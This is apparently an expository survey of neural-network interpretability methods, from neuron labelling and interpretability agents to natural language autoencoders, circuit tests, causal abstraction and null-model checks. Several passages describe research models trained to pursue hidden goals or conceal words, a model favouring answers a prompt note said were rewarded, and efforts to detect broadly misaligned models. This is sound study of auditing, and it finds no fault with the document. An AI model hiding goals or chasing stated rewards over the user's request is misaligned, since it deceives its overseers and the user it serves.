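To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or had the highest activations. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

They also tried random directions, which mix all 768 activations in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the resulting sets of top ten sentences. So a clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role, because arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce such themes just as readily.

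Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mainly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of activations, so if we picture each list as a point in space, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often close to each other and have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences come from a different part of the space each time. The annotated sample was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions. The researchers also found that some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction, sometimes in more than one dataset, so the neurons were not meaningless.

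It can also be impossible to tell which of two descriptions is right from one dataset. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model trained to translate English into Spanish on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose a masculine word might respond to doctors or to men. Only the first description would suggest a bias. The paper also cites a real feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations, but that did not generalise to ordinary web text.

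A partial remedy is to write descriptions from one dataset and test them on several others. Another is to create inputs for which rival descriptions give different predictions, as in the experiments on texture and shape.

### Systems that run their own experiments

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent of 2024, makes such inputs for neurons in vision models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, a question such as what a certain neuron responds to. GPT-4V can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a written prompt, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activations. It then uses the results to plan its next experiment. For a neuron that seems to respond to dogs, it could remove the dog from an image and check whether the activation drops.

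To evaluate MAIA, its developers had GPT-4 turn each description into seven prompts for pictures that should excite the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. They pooled the prompts from competing descriptions, had GPT-4 choose the ones that fitted each description best and least, and compared how strongly the resulting pictures excited the neuron. This test resembles the last score in the table of damaged labels, which is poor at detecting descriptions that are too narrow. "Winter in Canada", from the example of the six sentences, would pass easily because every picture of a Canadian winter would excite the neuron and the unrelated pictures wouldn't. The developers also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. For these, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by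 people.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), who include one of MAIA's developers, built a similar system for language models in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, describes the parts of circuits that researchers had already found. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". For each part, the agent proposes three to five hypotheses, chooses experiments, reads the results and repeats the process. In one experiment, it tested whether an attention head behaved the same way when "talked to" replaced "gave". The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per part.

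Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with those in published studies of six circuits, and did the same for a simpler system in which Claude saw one fixed batch of results and answered immediately. The agent had no consistent advantage. This may say as much about the test as about the agent, for two reasons:

- The published descriptions were sometimes doubtful. Researchers had called one head a "previous-token head", but on 150 other texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.
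- Claude could recite the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences from memory, with the layer and number of its heads. When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones, accuracy dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise. Claude was therefore using the evidence at least partly, but with less noise they couldn't separate good reasoning from memory.

One proposed test works without human descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test uses this to score how well each system sorted the heads into groups, from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's 0.03 on average, the simpler system's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. On some other circuits, the simpler system matched or beat the agent. The test doesn't measure whether the descriptions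 are accurate, since two heads may belong together even if the description of their shared job is wrong.

### Putting an activation into words

Some recent methods use a model to describe an activation directly, without the examples. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Researchers test the oracles on questions with known answers. But the text the other model was reading may be enough to answer these questions, and an oracle might reconstruct that text from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether the text was enough by giving the describing model the text and no activations, and found that on some tasks the activations added nothing.

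Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that doesn't need known answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations h into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activations. If its attempt is ĥ and the average over many texts is h̄, the measure of success is

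1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E stands for an average over texts. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the paragraphs to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which kept the verbaliser's language readable, but its descriptions still included invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes their figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes, and trusting a claim more if it appears on several neighbouring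 tokens. Activation oracles also produce invented explanations. One explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks with a story about memorable brand names.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* then reports an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One autoencoder started from Claude's honest summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68. Yet 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, and even the first's share of plausible claims had dropped from 21% to 7.6%. The last paragraph of a description usually quoted the final token correctly, and an autoencoder trained on last paragraphs alone reached 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score. The larger Claude models had much more accurate descriptions, but the experiment shows that the reconstruction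 score can't be the reason to believe them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on other checks, including interventions. In one, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, and the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave even numbers because a note in its prompt said that even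 numbers were rewarded. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but argue that it need not be a "belief", as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it. They say it could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

Another test used a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, so the correct answer was known. Automated agents had to find the goal by questioning the model and inspecting its internals. Agents with an autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data, while agents with earlier tools had not done so reliably. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so its own weights may already have contained information about the goal.

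*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this difficulty. It describes three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word, and a verbaliser trained only on the original model. All three versions were given the same text, but the verbaliser gave a different answer for each, so it can't have been working from the text alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the hidden word for most such models by describing how their activations differed from the original's. On the harder task of detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, the method did better than a test based only on outputs but worse than the best existing ways of comparing two models.

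## How is a claim about an internal mechanism tested?

Suppose somebody can work out from the 78 units of the cat-and-dog network whether a photograph contains a sofa. The network may still not use this information to choose a label. Even if removing the units makes the labels much less accurate, the units may have been doing something unrelated to sofas. A claim about a mechanism therefore needs evidence that the network uses the information and evidence of what each part does with it.

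In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner give three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence the network's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the feature. Researchers gather evidence for these conditions mainly by probing, ablation and patching.

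### Reading, removing and swapping

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. They record the activations a₁ to aₙ for many inputs, label each input (sofa or no sofa), and fit a formula such as

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe is accurate on new photographs, the activations contain information that at least goes along with sofas. But the probe might be responding to indoor lighting, and the network might ignore both. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

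In an ablation, researchers disable part of the network and measure what gets worse. This shows whether the output depends on that part, but reveals little about what the part does. A unit that adds a constant amount that later units rely on could look as important as one that detects sofas. If nothing gets worse, the part may still normally contribute to the output, because another part may take over when it is disabled.

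Researchers must also choose a replacement for the missing activation. Setting it to zero is simple, but if a unit's activation is always close to 5, a zero gives later layers a value they have never received. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over some set of inputs, which removes whatever varies within the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input.

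Activation patching also copies an activation from one run of the network into another, but usually to find out what information the activation carries. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, a change in the answer shows that the copied activation carries information about that difference and that the network uses it. One example is the test that replaced a neuron's activation for 2023 with its activation for 2000. Patching supports a more specific conclusion than ablation does, but that conclusion can still be uncertain. Lee and colleagues point out that many interventions on features affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Different features can also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause.

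### How GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John

The best-known attempt to combine these methods is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the Mary-and-John sentences mentioned earlier ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"). The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

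The measure of success was the difference between the model's scores for the two names, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56 in favour of the right name, which makes that name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

A simple algorithm can do this task. It finds the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads, in seven groups, carry out this algorithm.

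| Group | Claimed job |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record, at the second "John", to find the first |
| Duplicate-token heads | Find the first "John" directly from the second |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
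| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one part sends to another along a chosen route and leaves its other effects alone. For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then replaced each head's direct contribution to the output, in turn, with its contribution in the second version. The score difference dropped sharply for three heads, which they called the name movers.

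Showing that these heads copy names required further tests. On average, the heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one given name. For more than 95% of the names, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next traced the circuit back to four S-inhibition heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to "John". The heads carry mainly the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. When the researchers altered the position information coming from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the score difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of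 that effect. This is good evidence about what the signal contains, which an ablation could not have provided.

### Three tests of the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the 26 heads together. They kept these heads at the word positions where they were supposed to act, and replaced all other head activations with averages from the three-name sentences. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They called this test faithfulness.

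A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model ran two copies of an algorithm side by side, either copy alone would pass the test. The model had similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the score difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. Removing randomly chosen sets of heads, or whole groups, produced no large gaps, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets that left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original score difference.

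In their third test, minimality, they checked whether every head in the circuit was needed. For each head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the score difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, and some heads only just met it.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it failed the completeness test more easily, because removing a whole group of heads hurt its performance far more than the full model's. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would have seemed the better explanation, although it was worse.

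Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the error. Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found these examples without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads behaved on them in a way their account doesn't cover.

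Another gap is that they left the layers of ordinary units intact. Removing all but the first of these layers made the model unable to do the task, so the units contribute something that a list of heads leaves out.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and researchers can compare new findings with the published circuit.

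### A score that depends on how it is measured

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small, seemingly reasonable changes. The circuit scored well over 100% in some versions, meaning that it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and below 0% in others, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. Among seven earlier studies, no two had used exactly the same method.

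One choice is whether to remove whole heads or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, at the word positions named in the original account, the median score was well over 100%. This result is awkward because that version of the test best matches what the original account claimed. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from single sentences instead of averages, and lower still when the removal ignored word positions.

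The circuit's score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on most sentences.

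But some of these disagreements are about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Averages taken over sentences about people preserve the information that a name should come next, because this is true of all the sentences, whereas zeros remove it. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the parts that cause the model to output a name should use zeros, while one who takes that step for granted should use averages.

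Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. It computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit by that method, but it does when the activations are set to zero instead. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such networks. All three found exactly the right circuit once their search used the same kind of removal as the one used to define the correct circuit they were compared with.

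So the 87% depends on both the circuit and the particular procedure used to test it, and a single percentage can't establish how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. This doesn't refute the account of the name movers, which has separate support from what they attend to and copy.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

Without a standard of comparison it is also hard to say whether 87% is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the claim that small circuits carry out a model's abilities into statistical tests. An ideal circuit should perform as well as the model, contain everything the model needs for the task, and contain nothing superfluous. They derived a strict test from each requirement:

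- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. They allowed the chance of winning to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, the performance of the rest of the model should bear no statistical relation to the performance of the intact model.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a piece of them. A circuit failed if some connection of its own clearly didn't matter more than 90% of these pieces.

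The tests were applied to six published circuits, two of them in compiled transformers. Among the other four, the induction circuit continues repeated sequences, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
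| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test were the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller transformers that researchers use as toy examples.

A circuit could fail all three of these strict tests and still be mostly right, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, which would be very unlikely if Wang and colleagues had chosen their heads by chance. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without much effect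 on faithfulness.

Removing a circuit was a poor test by itself. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from an altered sentence did more damage than replacing the entire model's. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead, so it seems to come from the choice of replacement.

A pass also calls for caution, because a circuit passes the tests of equivalence and independence if the data fail to show a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real difference. The clean passes of the compiled transformers are reassuring, but they don't show that the tests would catch every bad circuit.

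### Same shape, same face

Most of these tests are meant to find which parts matter, without directly testing whether the parts together carry out a particular algorithm, such as dropping the repeated name. Researchers can test that with causal abstraction. They write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, match each variable to some part of the network, and check whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

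Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, here two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

1. B₁ is true if the two shapes are the same.
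2. B₂ is true if the two faces are the same.
3. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

They also give a small network with hand-written weights. Its inputs are x₁ and x₂ for the shapes (say 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square) and x₃ and x₄ for the faces (1 for a smile and 0 for a frown). The first layer has four units:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

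If the shapes match, H₁ and H₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. H₃ and H₄ do the same for the faces. With s = H₁ + H₂ and f = H₃ + H₄, the rest of the network computes

Y = max(0, |s − f| − 0.99s − 0.99f).

The network's answer is "yes" if Y is 0 and "no" if Y is larger.

The hypothesis is that H₁ and H₂ together play the role of B₁, and H₃ and H₄ together play the role of B₂. The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. The base is two diamonds, a smile and a frown. The source is a diamond, a square and two smiles. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base, but sets H₃ and H₄ to the activations they had on the source.

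| | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with H₃ and H₄ from the source | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

The same intervention on the algorithm keeps B₁ from the base, where it is true because the shapes match, and takes B₂ from the source, where it is true because the faces match. Combining the two gives "yes", as in the network. This is a demanding prediction, since the answer to both original inputs was "no". If H₃ and H₄ had stored only the source's final answer, the result would have been "no" again.

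The interchange also illustrates the third condition for representation. The input still shows a smile and a frown, but H₃ and H₄ are now in the state that normally represents matching faces. The network gives the wrong answer that this misrepresentation would produce.

One success proves little, so researchers repeat the procedure with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchanges in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The 16 possible inputs make 256 combinations of base and source, and this network matches the algorithm on all of them, whether the swap is for B₁ or for B₂. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. The percentage needs to be compared with a baseline. Swapping two units that had no effect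 would still score 50% here, because the algorithm's answer stays the same in half of the swaps.

### Variables that no single unit holds

Networks that learn the task from examples are less tidy. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers could not match the two variables to separate groups of units in a trained network, but they could after rotating the activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) has a simple example of why this helps. Two units store two yes-or-no facts, x₁ and x₂ (each 0 or 1), but at a tilt of 20 degrees:

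Y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
Y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Swapping Y₁ alone would disturb both facts, so the experimenter has to undo the tilt, swap one fact and then restore the tilt. In a real network nobody knows the tilt in advance. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation that makes the swaps give the results the algorithm predicts.

This flexibility can weaken the test. Rotations are a fairly simple kind of translation, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if researchers may use translations of any complexity, then under mild conditions they can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

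Geiger and colleagues accept such matches as a minimal sense in which a network implements an algorithm, but say that not all of them explain much. A good explanation should also help predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who compares shapes and faces by the algorithm above should be able to compare pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. For the same reason, they think a simple algorithm with a few errors may explain more than a complicated one that accounts for every exception.

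### Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a language model's internal mechanism helps predict if its answers will be right when the inputs change. They used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the Mary-and-John task, they instructed the model to output the name that isn't repeated. It was right 98% of the time with common American names and 83% with the names of ancient Chinese poets.

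The algorithm they assumed has one key variable: whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. This resembles the position signal that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Using sentences that the model gets right, find the activations that carry this variable, by distributed alignment search.
2. Run the model on a new sentence, perhaps one in which the right answer is the first of two poets.
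3. Copy the activations for the variable into runs on several of the old sentences, including some whose answer was the second name.
4. Check how reliably the model now gives the first name. If it does so consistently, predict that its answer about the poets was right.

They compared this with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its own answer, and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

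| Method | American names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on activations outside the variable | 0.737 | 0.541 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe on the variable | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Value probing (how clearly the variable has one value) | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The comparison is informative because the probes differ only in which activations they use. All of them predicted correctness to some extent on familiar names, but the two that did not use the mechanism were little better than guessing on Chinese names. Value probing also did badly, so knowing the variable was not sufficient.

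Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten cases (five tasks, each with two kinds of change to the inputs). It was weaker where less was known about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, for which Huang and colleagues assumed only a mechanism for selecting an option, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810.

The method doesn't identify in advance which kinds of name will cause errors, and it requires several extra runs of the model for each new sentence. Confidence is also only one way to predict errors from outputs, and asking the same question in several wordings might work better. But the method did predict errors on Chinese names better than confidence did, using a variable that the researchers had located with American names alone.

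Activations with higher interchange accuracy generally gave better predictions, but some in early layers had high interchange accuracy and predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

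## Can a false explanation pass these tests?

Researchers have no known correct explanation of GPT-2 to compare theirs against, so if a wrong account of a circuit passes every test, they may never notice. They can check the methods themselves only on systems where they already know the truth, either because people designed the system or because it contains nothing to find.

### A processor running Donkey Kong

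Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors up to the parts that fetch an instruction, decode it and add two numbers, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the explanation that engineering students learn. They used a simulation that another team had built by photographing the chip and tracing its 3,510 transistors. They had the simulated chip start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal.

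First they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

No transistor on the chip is specific to one game, although the 186 appear to be, some to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders. Each is part of a simple device, such as an adder, that different programs use in different ways, and the list would probably not carry over to a fourth game. The measurements are correct, since the game does fail without that transistor, but they don't show what the transistor does. Researchers who ablate a network's units can make the same mistake of inferring a unit's function from what fails without it.

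Jonas and Kording also counted how often each transistor switched on when the latest pixel had a given brightness. A few responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as some brain cells do. The researchers displayed five of these transistors, knowing that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The brightness and the switching probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

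A third method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect its accumulator. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

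Finally, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are true, but they explain very little about how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording had also picked six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they showed the clearest matches out of 150 comparisons.

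"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that the damage experiment would have revealed more if the chip could have been made to repeat one operation, such as addition. The researchers could also have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Interpretability researchers can often isolate one task, as the Mary-and-John sentences do, and start from a proposed algorithm, as in causal abstraction. The study is therefore strong evidence against working out what parts do from damage and correlations alone, but weaker evidence against interventions that test a definite hypothesis.

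### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to change with the photographs. The analysis tested each small volume of the scan separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but this analysis did not.

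*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the name to neural networks. A dead salmon, in this sense, is an explanation produced by running a complete analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper's example is a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions in which these averages varied. In several layers, some of the directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the reviewer's verdict better than chance.

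Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, which is probably real. A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. A sentence containing "awful" therefore still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference. Its success doesn't show that the network has computed whether the reviewer liked the film.

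The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random start or the number of tests | The uncorrected correlations in random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Looking for a rotation when the network stores a variable in a more complicated way |
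| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits that both reproduce the network's answers |
| Mismatch of measurement and claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | Citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment |

More data helps only with the first of these.

### A test against random networks

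The paper's remedy for dead salmons is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights, which serve as null models. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network and at most 80% accurate on any of 20 random ones. If training had made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If one random network had also reached 85%, p would be 2/21 ≈ 0.095, and the result would fail the test. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 1/101, and the trained network still passes if up to four of them match it.

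The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing. At no layer could the test tell them apart from probes on random networks, although the gap grew in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes for nouns, verbs and so on beat the random networks only in the middle layers.
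- **Geography.** Here the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings (the first list of activations for each token) and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

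The first result shows that this probe's accuracy is poor evidence of anything BERT learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a probe can do well on both kinds of network for different reasons. The geography test measures only what the later layers add to the embeddings, which are themselves a product of training. Researchers can use other null models to test different things, such as a network with a single block of layers randomised, one trained on shuffled labels or one from partway through training.

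Similar checks had already cast doubt on saliency maps, such as the highlighted pictures of the Komodo dragon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps could still look plausible after the network's weights had been randomised. A map that outlines the animal may therefore reflect the edges in the photograph rather than anything the network has learned.

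Beating the random networks shows that a result depends on training, but not that the explanation of the result is right. A false explanation of the Mary-and-John heads could easily pass this test if it named heads that matter but was wrong about what they do.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison for sparse autoencoders. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones on which the feature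 was active.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, though in the smallest models the random networks scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced every token with fresh noise each time it occurred, and the scores fell close to chance. In large models, then, the score apparently measures structure in the text, which random weights preserve.

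Descriptions of features in random networks can be true. If a feature is active on the word "Canada" and nowhere else, then "the word Canada" describes it perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about Canada. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models most features were active on only one or a few tokens, but the usual score doesn't detect this difference.

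In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions were random and fixed. In another, they started random and could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a third, the autoencoder couldn't learn which inputs each feature should respond to, except by adjusting a threshold.

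| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

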